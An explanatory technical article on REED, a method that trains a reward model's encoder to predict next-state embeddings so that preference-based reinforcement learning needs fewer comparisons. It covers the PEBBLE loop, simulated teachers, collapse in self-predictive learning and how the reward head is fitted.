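# Dynamics-aware state-action representations for reward learning from scarce feedback

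## Learning a reward from comparisons, and how little the labels cover

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns more. For many tasks, nobody knows how to specify the reward, so preference-based reinforcement learning learns it from comparisons. A teacher, usually a person, watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and says which is better. A neural network called the reward model learns to assign rewards that agree with these choices, and the agent trains on those rewards.

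While the teacher compares a few dozen pairs of clips, the agent records hundreds of thousands of steps that nobody looks at. Dynamics-aware reward learning uses those steps to train part of the reward model to predict what each action does in each state, then fits the reward on top of that part. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) presents a version from Apple called REED, for Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics.

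### A walking robot

The walker is a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. It is one of the test problems in *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), which are built on a physics simulator. At each time step the agent receives a *state*, here 24 numbers that *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) lists as body orientations, torso height and velocities. The agent responds with an *action*, six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the joints. The simulator then computes the next state.

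The *dynamics* is the rule that maps a state and an action to the next state. It can be random, and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a probability distribution over next states. In the walker, the same state and action always lead to the same next state. A *transition* is one recorded step (state, action, next state). The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the *return* is the sum of rewards over a stretch of behaviour.

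In the walking task, the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and it is higher when the walker's torso is upright, the walker is high enough and it moves forward faster. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so returns range from 0 to 1,000. Agents usually can't reach 1,000, but *dm_control* (2020) treats any return below 800 as clearly sub-optimal.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found in *PEBBLE* that even with this tidy reward, a trained walker could reach the maximum score while walking on one leg. They got it to walk on both legs using 200 comparisons that they made themselves.

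### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced the modern form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They cut the agent's experience into *segments*, short runs of consecutive state-action pairs, and showed them to contractors as clips one or two seconds long. The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and each experiment used between half an hour and five hours of their time.

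A preference is not a number, so the reward model needs a bridge from one to the other. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the reward that the model assigns to a state-action pair, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the sums of those rewards over the two segments. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers segment 1 is

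$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

If the sums are 3 and 2, the probability is $e^3/(e^3+e^2)$, or 0.73. Only the difference matters, so sums of 30 and 29 also give 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where a gap in Elo points gives the chance of winning. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that reward models for chatbots are trained with the same formula, using whole answers in place of segments.

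Training then adjusts the network to make the teacher's actual answers probable. The loss for one comparison is the cross-entropy

$$-\big[\,y_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + y_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\,\big],$$

where $(y_1, y_2)$ is (1, 0) if the teacher chose segment 1, (0, 1) for segment 2, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. In the example, an answer of "segment 1" costs 0.31 and "segment 2" costs 1.31. The surprising answer produces the larger correction.

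If the teacher chose segment 1, the gradient pushes up the predicted reward of every pair in segment 1 and pushes down that of every pair in segment 2, all by the same amount. The teacher may have noticed only that the walker stumbled at step 31, but the label doesn't record this. Only other comparisons, with different mixtures of good and bad steps, can separate the stumble from the 49 steps around it.

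The formula also assumes that people judge a segment by its summed reward, which is debatable. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compares this assumption with the alternative that people judge by regret, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best available behaviour. Labels from subjects taught to judge by regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than labels from a control group. Teaching subjects to judge by summed reward worked less well.

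### The PEBBLE loop

PEBBLE, the 2021 method from Lee, Smith and Abbeel, learns the reward and the policy together. REED mostly builds on it, so the steps below use Metcalf and colleagues' settings for the walker with a budget of 50 comparisons.

1. The agent explores with no task reward at all, for about 9,000 steps. It earns an artificial reward for novelty: the logarithm of the distance between its current state and a near neighbour among the states already in the *replay buffer*, the store of all its transitions. A policy that starts out random mostly twitches on the floor, and comparing two clips of twitching teaches the reward model very little.
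2. Every 20,000 steps the program chooses five pairs of segments to show the teacher. It draws many candidates from the buffer and runs each through an ensemble of three reward models. The pairs on which the three predictions vary most go to the teacher.
3. The teacher labels the five pairs, and the program adds them to the set of all comparisons so far.
4. The reward models train on that set with the cross-entropy loss.
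5. The program goes back through the whole replay buffer and replaces every stored reward with the new model's estimate.
6. The policy trains on the relabelled buffer and collects new transitions until the next round of questions.

Step 5, relabelling, is needed because of the algorithm in step 6. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which is *off-policy*, meaning it keeps learning from old transitions, including ones that earlier versions of the policy collected. The agent therefore needs much less new experience, but without relabelling it would train on a mixture of rewards from several outdated models. When Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE's components separately on a four-legged robot, relabelling improved performance substantially and exploration improved it further.

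The case for step 2 is weaker. By default, PEBBLE picked pairs whose predicted preference was close to even, with selection by disagreement as an option. REED always selects by disagreement. Both selection methods beat random choice on the four-legged robot, but neither did on the walker. Christiano and colleagues had already found tasks where selecting by disagreement made results worse.

PrefPPO, the usual point of comparison, is the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues with a newer learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is *on-policy*, so it learns only from what the current policy has just done and then empties the buffer. Stale rewards are therefore no longer a problem, but PPO needs much more experience. A method that learns from PrefPPO's unlabelled transitions would have to keep its own copy of them.

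Many later methods build on PEBBLE and keep much the same loop. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) lists versions that change how the agent explores, which pairs it submits and how it filters out bad labels.

### Fifty answers and half a million transitions

Fifty comparisons of two 50-step segments contain at most 5,000 state-action pairs, and fewer if segments overlap. The walker trains for 500,000 steps, so the labels cover at most 1% of the agent's experience. They also give little information about any single pair, since each label applies to 100 pairs at once. These 50 labels must determine the reward network's roughly 140,000 weights (30 inputs, then three layers of 256 units).

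The limit of fifty comparisons is deliberately strict. Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE between 400 and 1,400 comparisons on locomotion tasks, and it needed all 1,400 to match an agent trained on the true reward. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) still used 500 to 5,000 comparisons to study the walker.

The imbalance also depends heavily on the task. The table shows the imbalance calculated from the settings in Metcalf and colleagues. In the button press task, a robot arm pushes a button.

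| Task | Comparisons | Steps per segment | Labelled pairs, at most | Transitions in the run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 1% |
| Walker | 500 | 50 | 50,000 | 500,000 | 10% |
| Button press | 2,500 | 25 | 125,000 | 500,000 | 25% |
| Button press | 10,000 | 25 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 100% |

With 10,000 comparisons on button press, the labelled segments could in principle cover the entire run, so any benefit from unlabelled transitions there does not come mainly from covering parts of the run that the labels missed.

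Metcalf and colleagues also point out that the standard reward model scores each state-action pair on its own. The Bradley-Terry formula adds up 50 separate scores for each clip, and the network never receives the next state as an input. In the walker this loses no information, because the state and action together determine what happens next. But the network would have to learn the physics of a falling robot from 50 clip comparisons. The buffer holds half a million examples of that physics, which the standard method uses only to train the policy.

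### Simulated teachers and the benchmarks

Hardly any of the evidence in this field comes from human feedback, because comparing several methods across tasks, feedback budgets and ten random seeds would take people far too many hours. Researchers instead use *simulated teachers*, programs that compute each answer from the task's true reward. The agent never receives that reward, but researchers can also use it afterwards to measure the agent's performance.

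A teacher that always picks the segment with the higher return is unrealistic, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) defined a set of flawed teachers in *B-Pref*. REED's experiments use six types of teacher, which Metcalf and colleagues order from least to most noisy.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the segment with the higher true return |
| Skip | As oracle, but discards some pairs |
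| Myopic | As oracle, but weights late steps more, by a factor of 0.9 per step |
| Equal | As oracle, but declares a tie when the returns are close |
| Mistake | As oracle, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Noisy | Draws its answer at random, with odds that depend on the true returns |

The myopic teacher puts about two thirds of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step segment. The equal teacher treats two segments as tied if their returns are within 0.5% of the agent's recent average return, which is 3 points for a walker that averages 600 per episode. The skip teacher in B-Pref discards a pair when both segments are poor, as a person might, whereas REED's version discards a random 10% of pairs, which amounts to having slightly fewer labels.

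Only the mistake and noisy teachers give wrong answers, and their errors follow different patterns. B-Pref's noisy teacher (labeled "Stoc") follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it errs mostly when the two returns are close. With true returns of 30 and 28 it errs about 12% of the time, and with 30 and 10 practically never. The mistake teacher errs just as often on an obvious pair as on a close one, which the formula cannot represent. In Lee and colleagues' tests, PEBBLE and PrefPPO both often did badly with either teacher.

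Simulated teachers seem adequate for ranking methods against each other, but they are a poorer guide to how many answers a real person would have to give. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the B-Pref teachers are too simple and models more complex errors, which depend on features of the behaviour. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained the same method on simulated and human labels, using a fixed dataset in place of a live agent. Average scores were 78.6 with simulated labels and 75.5 with human ones, but on one of the walker datasets the score fell from 108 to 91. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes comparisons in which most of its volunteers preferred the segment with the lower true return because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy, even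 though the interface displayed the returns.

The tasks come from two suites. DeepMind Control supplies locomotion tasks for the walker, a four-legged robot (quadruped-walk) and a running two-legged "cheetah". Meta-World has 50 manipulation tasks for a single simulated robot arm (*Meta-World+*, 2025), and researchers usually measure success rate on them. *Meta-World* (2019) introduced the suite to test whether agents can transfer skills between tasks, but preference-learning experiments mostly use one task at a time, such as button press or sweep into (sweeping an object into a hole).

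To compare results across tasks, researchers divide an agent's return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, which gives the *normalised return*. B-Pref divides one average return by the other, whereas Metcalf and colleagues compute the ratio at each point in training and then average the ratios. If an agent earns 100 early on, when the true-reward agent earns 200, and both later earn 900, its ratios are 0.5 and 1. Its normalised return is then 0.75, although it ends up performing just as well. A score of 0.66 on this measure therefore reflects both how fast the agent learned and how well it walked by the end. The score can exceed 1 when the learned reward is easier to learn from than the true one.

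### The proposal

Metcalf and colleagues base REED on a guess about how people judge behavior. They note that people find it hard to score a single state-action pair, and infer that people probably judge outcomes, such as where the robot ended up, more than which torques it applied. This is plausible, but experiments with simulated teachers cannot confirm it, because those teachers compute their answers from a formula.

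Metcalf and colleagues propose training the reward model's encoder (the part that turns a state and an action into a vector of features) on every transition in the buffer, with an extra objective that makes the features predict the next state. The reward is then learned from the comparisons as a weighted sum of those features. They report that this cuts the comparisons needed on locomotion tasks by about a factor of ten, and give three hypotheses for why it should help. First, a model has to capture how state, action and next state relate if it is to learn preferences about transitions at all. Second, predicting the next state will make the reward generalise across states and actions with similar outcomes, so that two different torque patterns that both correct a stumble get similar rewards even if the teacher only judged one of them. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based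 Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022), an earlier workshop version, states this hypothesis more strongly, as generalisation to state-action pairs that appear in no comparison. Third, a reward model trained on everything the policy has experienced should give steadier estimates while the reward and the policy are both still changing.

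## Training a representation to predict the next state

Metcalf and colleagues train REED's encoder with a *temporal-consistency objective*, which requires the encoder's features for a state and an action to predict the features of the next state. The replay buffer already holds every next state, so this training needs no feedback from a teacher.

### One transition through the network

An *embedding* is the vector of features that a network computes from an input. Suppose the walker is in some state, applies six torques and ends up in a new state. With the layer sizes Metcalf and colleagues chose for the walker, the network processes this transition as follows.

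1. A state encoder turns the 24 numbers of the state into an embedding of 20 numbers. It is a single layer of weighted sums followed by a simple nonlinear function.
2. An action encoder of the same kind turns the six torques into 10 numbers.
3. The network joins the two into a vector of 30 numbers and passes it through three layers of 256 units. The output, 256 numbers, is the *state-action representation*.
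4. A linear layer predicts the next state's embedding. Each of its 20 outputs is a weighted sum of the 256 features.
5. A second linear layer, the projector, compresses the prediction to five numbers.
6. The real next state goes through the state encoder from step 1 and the projector from step 5. The resulting five numbers are the target.
7. The loss compares prediction and target by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

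Training then adjusts the weights used in steps 1 to 5 to move the prediction closer to the target. A *stop-gradient* keeps the target fixed during this adjustment, even though some of the same weights produced it. Without it, training could also reduce the loss by moving the target towards the prediction, which teaches the network nothing about walking.

The linear layer in step 4 is deliberately weak. It can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so the encoder has to learn how the torques affect the next state. A deep predictor could learn this itself from features that merely list the state and the action. The predictor and projector together have about 5,000 weights, compared with about 140,000 in the encoder.

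The target is the embedding of the next state alone. Acharjee and Ravindran (2026) explain the advantage of this choice in *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics*. Their agent uses almost the same design as REED, with a state-action embedding and a linear predictor, to estimate the long-run value of actions. They considered predicting the embedding of the next state together with the next action. The effect of the torques on the robot does not depend on the policy, but the next action does, so a target that included it would shift whenever the policy changed.

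Metcalf and colleagues run this training each time they update the reward model, just before they choose new questions for the teacher. For the walker, each round is 20 passes over the stored transitions. Each reward model in the ensemble has its own copy of the prediction network.

### Predicting embeddings instead of observations

The objective comes from *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, in which Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020) wanted an agent to learn an Atari game from 100,000 steps, about two hours of play. An earlier method learned to predict the game screen pixel by pixel and used the predictions as extra practice data, but it took several weeks to train. Predicting pixels also means predicting scenery that has no bearing on the game. Schwarzer and colleagues' method, *self-predictive representations* (SPR), predicts the embeddings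 of the next five screens without generating images.

SPR reached a median score of 0.415 over 26 games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. The best earlier method reached 0.268. Without the small random shifts and colour changes applied to the images during training, SPR scored 0.307.

Much of the benefit depended on predicting several steps ahead. With one-step prediction, the agent's median was 0.301, lower than the 0.346 it reached with no prediction loss, although its mean was higher (0.570 against 0.480). Schwarzer and colleagues warn that a handful of games determine the median. REED predicts only one step ahead when its inputs are state vectors. Metcalf and colleagues tried longer horizons with state vectors and found no real difference.

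REED changes SPR in two other ways. SPR feeds the action to the predictor, a small convolutional network, so its representation describes only the state. REED's reward also depends on the action, so it feeds the action to the encoder and reduces the predictor to one linear layer. SPR also trains its encoder on the game's reward while training it to predict. REED has no access to the true reward and uses its few comparisons only after the prediction phase.

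Current latent world models, which are networks that simulate the consequences of a robot's actions, still follow nearly the same basic recipe. *ActField* (2026) describes them as using an encoder, a predictor that receives the action, and a stop-gradient on the target, without reconstructing pixels.

The case for embeddings is weaker for the walker than for Atari. The walker's raw state is only 24 numbers, all about the robot's own body, so an embedding has no scenery to leave out.

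### The two losses

Write $\hat y$ for the five predicted numbers and $y$ for the target. REED's *distillation loss* is simply the negative cosine similarity,

$$L_{\text{distil}} = -\cos(\hat y, y),$$

with a stop-gradient on $y$. In this version, one more linear layer, the prediction head, processes the prediction before the comparison. The *contrastive loss* instead turns the comparison into a multiple-choice question. It collects candidate next states $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from other transitions in the same training batch, includes the true one, and computes

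$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\hat y, y)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(\hat y, y_k)/\tau}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the true next state. The number $\tau$ is the *temperature*, which sets how strongly small differences in similarity count. REED uses 0.005. (In the formula as Metcalf and colleagues print it, the sum in the denominator leaves out the true next state. The fraction is then no longer a probability and the loss can fall below zero. The version here is the usual one.)

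Suppose the prediction has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the true next state and 0.97 with each of two other states. At a temperature of 0.005, the gap of 0.02 becomes 4, so the true state gets $e^4$, or about 55, times the weight of each other state. Its probability is 0.96 and the loss is 0.04. At a temperature of 0.5, the same gap gives the true state only 1.04 times the weight of each other state. Its probability is 0.34, barely above the 1/3 expected from random guessing, and the loss is 1.07.

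The distillation loss is −0.99 at either temperature, and it would still be −0.99 if the two other states matched the prediction perfectly. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) distinguishes two families of methods on this basis. Contrastive methods pull related inputs together and push different inputs apart, while non-contrastive methods only pull related inputs together.

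A very low temperature makes sense when all the states in a batch look alike, because the training signal lies in small differences. The drawback is that, if the agent has hardly moved, the loss penalises the network for failing to separate the right candidate from supposedly wrong ones that are nearly identical to it. The number of candidates also matters. The walker's batches contain 12 transitions, which gives about two dozen candidates in Metcalf and colleagues' formula, while the batches for sweep into contain 256.

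Neither loss is better on every benchmark. SPR consistently beat contrastive alternatives on Atari, while Metcalf and colleagues saw no clear advantage for either loss on the locomotion tasks. On Meta-World, the contrastive version was much more robust, for reasons related to collapse.

### Collapse

The distillation loss has a trivial solution in which the encoder gives every state the same vector. The prediction then always matches the target and the loss reaches its minimum of −1, but the features contain no information. This failure is called *collapse*. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging State and History Representations* that a constant encoder perfectly satisfies the requirement that the next features be predictable from the current features and the action. In partial collapse, the features still vary, but many of them carry the same information.

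Yet such training usually works. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, found a reason in a simplified setting where the encoder and predictor are both linear. The features of a state $x$ are $z = \Phi^\top x$, the predictor is $P$, and the error in predicting the features of the next state $y$ is $e = P^\top z - \Phi^\top y$. They assume a stop-gradient on the target and a predictor that is always optimal for the current features.

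The best linear predictor leaves errors that are uncorrelated with its inputs, so $\mathbb{E}[z e^\top] = 0$. If any correlation remained, $P$ could use it to predict better. With the target held fixed, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $\Phi$ is $2\,\mathbb{E}[x e^\top]P^\top$. Multiplying by $\Phi^\top$ gives

$$\Phi^\top \cdot 2\,\mathbb{E}[x e^\top]P^\top = 2\,\mathbb{E}[z e^\top]P^\top = 0.$$

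Every update is therefore at right angles to the existing features, so the matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$, which determines the lengths of the features and the angles between them, stays constant during training. The features can rotate together, but two different features can't become identical.

The proof needs both assumptions, and Tang and colleagues tested them on 100 randomly generated environments with two features each. When they let the gradient flow through the target, or added noise to the predictor, the two features gradually aligned. Ni and colleagues extended the result, still for linear networks, to predictors that receive the action and to slowly updated targets.

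This may offer REED little protection. Tang and colleagues suggest that real systems come close to an optimal predictor because the predictor is usually much smaller than the encoder and so learns faster. But in REED's walker network, the state encoder that produces the targets has 500 weights, while the network between its output and the prediction has about 145,000.

Experiments with deep networks give a better idea of which safeguards matter.

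Removing the stop-gradient cut SPR's median score from 0.415 to 0.278. To measure the effect inside the network, Ni and colleagues fed 512 inputs to an encoder with 50 features and computed the *rank* of the outputs, which is the number of independent directions they span. Without a stop-gradient, the rank fell well below 50 and the agents earned less reward on simulated locomotion tasks. The rank fell further on tasks with more input variables.

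Many methods compute the target with a second, slow encoder, whose weights are a moving average of the main encoder's past weights. On 20 grid-world puzzles with rare rewards, Ni and colleagues found that a slow target preserved the representation's rank, whereas computing the target with the current encoder reduced it, even with a stop-gradient. REED uses the current encoder with a stop-gradient and has no image augmentation. SPR also used the current encoder with a stop-gradient when it had image augmentation, but switched to a slow target when it did not.

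With a plain squared error, an encoder can cut the loss to a quarter by halving all its outputs. Cosine similarity prevents this because it normalises the outputs and compares only their directions. When Schwarzer and colleagues replaced it with a squared error, SPR's median score fell to 0.040, barely above random play. But Ni and colleagues recommend a squared error with a slowly updated target, and Acharjee and Ravindran use the same combination, so normalisation is not always necessary.

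Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that SPR's reward loss also discouraged collapse, because an encoder with constant output can't distinguish good situations from bad. This would explain why SPR worked without a slow target, while a related method for images did poorly without one. Training the reward on only fifty comparisons would presumably discourage collapse less.

The contrastive loss directly rules out complete collapse. If all embeddings are identical, every candidate is equally likely, so with 24 candidates the loss is $\log 24$, or about 3.2. An encoder that distinguishes between states gets a loss close to zero.

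### What the features capture

Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee useful features. Tang and colleagues also worked out what a linear encoder learns when the predictor averages over the policy's actions. A feature here assigns one number to each state. For some features, the expected value at the next step is the current value times a constant $\lambda$, whatever the state. These features are eigenvectors of the transition matrix, and $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. If $\lambda$ is near 1 or −1, the feature is easy to predict one step ahead. If it is near 0, the current value is almost no help in predicting the next.

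Under idealised conditions, training never decreases a score that equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, $\lambda^2$, when the features are eigenvectors. If an encoder has room for $k$ features, the score is highest when it represents the $k$ most predictable ones. This resembles applying principal component analysis, a standard technique for compressing data, to the dynamics.

Tang and colleagues give the example of a two-state system that switches state with probability 0.9. A feature that is +1 in one state and −1 in the other has an expected next value of −0.8 times its current value, so it scores 0.64. A feature that is 1 in both states never changes, so it scores the maximum of 1. By this measure, an encoder with room for only one feature would ideally learn the constant one, which can't distinguish the two states.

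This problem is general. *R2R2* (2026) notes that every transition matrix has an eigenvalue of 1, with the constant feature as an eigenvector. For agents that reuse stored experience intensively, the *R2R2* method adds redundancy reduction, which discourages features from duplicating one another. REED seems to fit this description, since it makes 20 passes over the buffer at every update.

The theory also assumes conditions that are far from realistic. States must be equally common, and moving from one state to another must be as likely as moving back. A walker, for example, falls over much more easily than it gets up. Even in the two-state example, training that starts near the informative feature ends at a mixture of the two features without reaching the maximum.

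REED's predictor receives the action, which changes what the encoder learns. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to this case. Each action now has its own eigenvalue for a given feature, and the score becomes the average of the squares:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_a[\lambda_a^2]}_{\text{action given}} = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}_a[\lambda_a])^2}_{\text{action averaged out}} + \operatorname{Var}_a(\lambda_a).$$

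The extra term is the variance across actions, so training with the action favours features that different actions affect differently.

For example, a lamp can be on (+1) or off (−1). Leaving the switch alone keeps the lamp's state with probability 0.95, so $\lambda$ is 0.9, and pressing the switch flips it with probability 0.95, so $\lambda$ is −0.9. If an agent presses the switch half the time, the lamp's next state is equally likely to be on or off, regardless of its current state, and an encoder trained without actions gives the lamp a score of 0. An encoder trained with actions gives it 0.81. A feature whose eigenvalue is 0.5 whatever the agent does scores 0.25 in both cases, so it ranks above the lamp only when the encoder is trained without actions.

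This is encouraging for reward learning, because a reward model has to distinguish good actions from bad ones in the same state. Khetarpal and colleagues also found that action-conditioned training worked better overall in small grid worlds and classic control tasks, with two learning algorithms. Their theory requires even stronger assumptions than Tang and colleagues', including that all actions share the same eigenvectors, and they call some of these assumptions "quite strong and impractical". It also describes a state encoder with a separate predictor for each action, whereas REED's encoder mixes the action into the features.

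Ni and colleagues show that the squared-error version of the objective measures exactly the intended quantity when the dynamics are deterministic, as in the walker. In a random environment, it also includes random variation in the next state, which no encoder can predict. With a stop-gradient, the features still correctly predict the average next embedding wherever training converges. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) examines the harder question of when an action-conditioned objective recovers the environment's causal mechanisms, and counts SPR among the close relatives of the methods it analyses.

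How much self-prediction helps varies. Ni and colleagues added it to a standard algorithm for simulated locomotion and greatly improved learning over 500,000 steps on every task except the one with a humanoid robot. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) reports that auxiliary tasks had only a small effect on its algorithm, which trains on large amounts of fresh data, but mattered more with fewer samples. Both results concern networks that estimate the value of actions. They suggest that self-prediction helps most when other training data is scarce, and a reward model trained on 50 comparisons is an extreme case of such scarcity.

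### Slow dynamics and repetitive data

The distillation version of REED collapsed on Meta-World's button press and sweep into tasks when the inputs were state vectors. Metcalf and colleagues found that the encoder had become a constant function that ignored the actions. They attributed the collapse to how similar the observations in the buffer were. The average cosine similarity was 0.9 for state vectors and 0.7 for images, and the image version did not collapse.

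When the inputs are this alike, a network can reach a low loss while learning very little. If many vectors have an average pairwise similarity of $c$, a constant prediction in their average direction has an average similarity of $\sqrt{c}$ with them, which is 0.95 for $c = 0.9$. If the embeddings were as alike as the raw observations, a constant prediction that used neither the state nor the action would already have a loss of −0.95. Learning everything about the effects of actions could lower the loss by only another 0.05, and making all the embeddings identical would lower it by the same amount. For $c = 0.7$, the constant prediction has an average similarity of 0.84, so the possible improvement is about three times as large.

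Similarity may not be the whole explanation, because the image version also has a different architecture. Its projector is deeper and compares 128 numbers, whereas the Meta-World state version has one linear layer and compares five. The image projector also begins with batch normalisation, which rescales each feature to vary by a standard amount across the batch. This magnifies small differences between embeddings and makes it harder for them to disappear. The image version also predicts five steps ahead on Meta-World. Metcalf and colleagues do not separate the effects of these factors, so a similarity of 0.7 isn't necessarily safe.

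When the dynamics are slow, a network can also score well by copying the current state and ignoring the action, even if its representation never collapses. The robot arm moves so little in one step that its current state is an excellent prediction of the next one.

Even without collapse, repetitive data leads to over-fitting. When the policy learns slowly or the states hardly vary, the buffer fills with near-copies of the same transitions. The encoder becomes very good at predicting those transitions, but in the "sweep into" task, the reward model became less accurate on the teacher's preferences. Metcalf and colleagues give the same reason for REED's smaller gains with PrefPPO, which learns slowly and so collects less varied experience.

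They used three remedies:

- **The contrastive loss** did not collapse on the Meta-World state inputs. The network has to tell the next state apart from others in the batch, so a constant encoder no longer minimises the loss.
- **Predicting five steps ahead** gives the arm time to move, which makes copying less effective. They used this for Meta-World images and describe it as important there.
- **Updating less often** limits over-fitting. On sweep into they trained on the prediction objective only at every fifth update of the reward model, with five passes over the data each time, compared with 20 for the walker.

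The experiments directly compare only the two losses. The longer horizon and the less frequent updates are tuning choices, and Metcalf and colleagues don't report how much each contributed. A slow target encoder is another obvious candidate, given what Ni and colleagues found in the grid worlds.

An encoder may learn little even from a large buffer, because another 100,000 transitions of an arm hovering in the same place add little information. Acharjee and Ravindran likewise warn that training an embedding jointly on reward and dynamics can produce degenerate solutions, particularly when rewards are rare or the data covers few of the possible states.

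### Other prediction targets

Collapse is a risk because the encoder produces its own target. Several older objectives instead take their target directly from the data. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Efficiency with Auxiliary Tasks in Non-Visual Environments* (2023) compares the common ones on inputs that, like the walker's, are not images. The table compares the main options with REED's objective.

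| Objective | What the network predicts | Does a constant encoder minimise the loss? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next embedding | Features of the next state, from state and action | Yes with distillation, no with contrast | The target changes as the encoder learns |
| Next raw state | The next state itself, from state and action | No | Irrelevant and noisy inputs count too |
| State difference | Next state minus current state | No | Irrelevant inputs count, and the targets can be tiny |
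| Inverse dynamics | The action, from two successive states | No | Features can omit whatever the action doesn't affect |
| Reconstruction | The current input, from its own embedding | No | Involves no actions at all |

Predicting the difference between successive states looks well suited to a slow robot arm. The arm's state changes little between steps, so a model trained to predict the next raw state can score well by copying the current one. When the model predicts differences instead, copying amounts to predicting zero and no longer scores well. The differences need rescaling, though, or the fastest-changing inputs will dominate the loss.

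Researchers can also combine objectives. DeepMDP, a predecessor of SPR, predicted next embeddings without a stop-gradient and added reconstruction to prevent collapse. *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) trains one encoder on both next-embedding prediction and inverse dynamics. It feeds the inferred action back into the forward predictor to check that this action leads to the right next state.

The best direct comparison between predicting embeddings and predicting raw observations comes from Ni and colleagues, who changed only the prediction target. When they added 16 to 256 random-noise inputs to simulated locomotion tasks, agents that predicted raw observations deteriorated much faster than agents that predicted embeddings. This is as expected, since noise can't be predicted and an encoder can leave it out. Predicting raw observations worked better on the 20 grid-world puzzles, which had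 clean observations and deterministic dynamics. Ni and colleagues therefore recommend predicting embeddings for noisy tasks and raw observations for tasks with sparse rewards.

The walker's state inputs are closer to the clean case, and 50 comparisons provide a sparse signal even though the underlying reward is not sparse. Predicting the raw next state, or the change in state, would also have removed the risk of collapse on Meta-World. Metcalf and colleagues tested only embedding targets, so their results don't show whether simpler targets would have worked as well for reward learning.

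## Fitting the reward on top of the representation

Information about which states the teacher likes has to come from the comparisons, because the encoder can't get it from predicting next states. REED keeps the PEBBLE loop almost unchanged but adds encoder training just before each round of questions.

### The training loop

Metcalf and colleagues print the whole procedure as an algorithm. After the initial exploration, the program repeats these steps.

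1. It adds the new transitions to a dataset for the prediction task.
2. It trains the encoder and the prediction layers on this dataset with the temporal-consistency loss.
3. It copies the encoder's weights into the reward model.
4. It picks pairs of segments by disagreement and shows them to the teacher.
5. It fits the reward model to all comparisons so far.
6. It relabels the replay buffer.
7. The policy trains and collects new transitions.

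Steps 4 to 7 come straight from PEBBLE. The policy receives the raw state, not the encoder's features, so the encoder can affect the policy only through the rewards.

The reward model consists of the encoder and a *linear head*, a final layer that computes a weighted sum of the 256 features. With its constant term, the head has 257 weights. A tanh function then squeezes the result to between −1 and 1, so a 50-step segment can score anything from −50 to 50. (The diagram in Metcalf and colleagues labels this part as a multi-layer network, but their text and code both have a single linear layer.)

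At five comparisons every 20,000 steps, the walker's budget of 50 comparisons runs out after ten rounds, about 200,000 steps into the run. Larger budgets on the walker also take ten rounds, with more comparisons in each. The encoder trains only when the reward model does. If both stop training when the comparisons run out, the encoder never trains on the last 300,000 or so transitions, and its advantage in data is smaller than the size of the full run suggests. The printed algorithm has no explicit stopping rule, so it is unclear whether they stop then.

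### Which weights each loss changes

| Loss | Encoder | Prediction layers | Reward head | Policy and its value networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal consistency | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Comparisons | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Policy learning | No | No | No | Yes |

The comparisons therefore train the encoder as well as the head, although Metcalf and colleagues describe the reward as a linear layer on top of the representation, which could suggest that the representation stays fixed. They use one symbol, $\psi$, for all the weights of the reward model, including those it shares with the prediction network, and they minimise the comparison loss over all of $\psi$. Their algorithm has no step that freezes the encoder, and it uses PEBBLE's procedure to fit the reward, in which Lee and colleagues also update every weight of the reward model.

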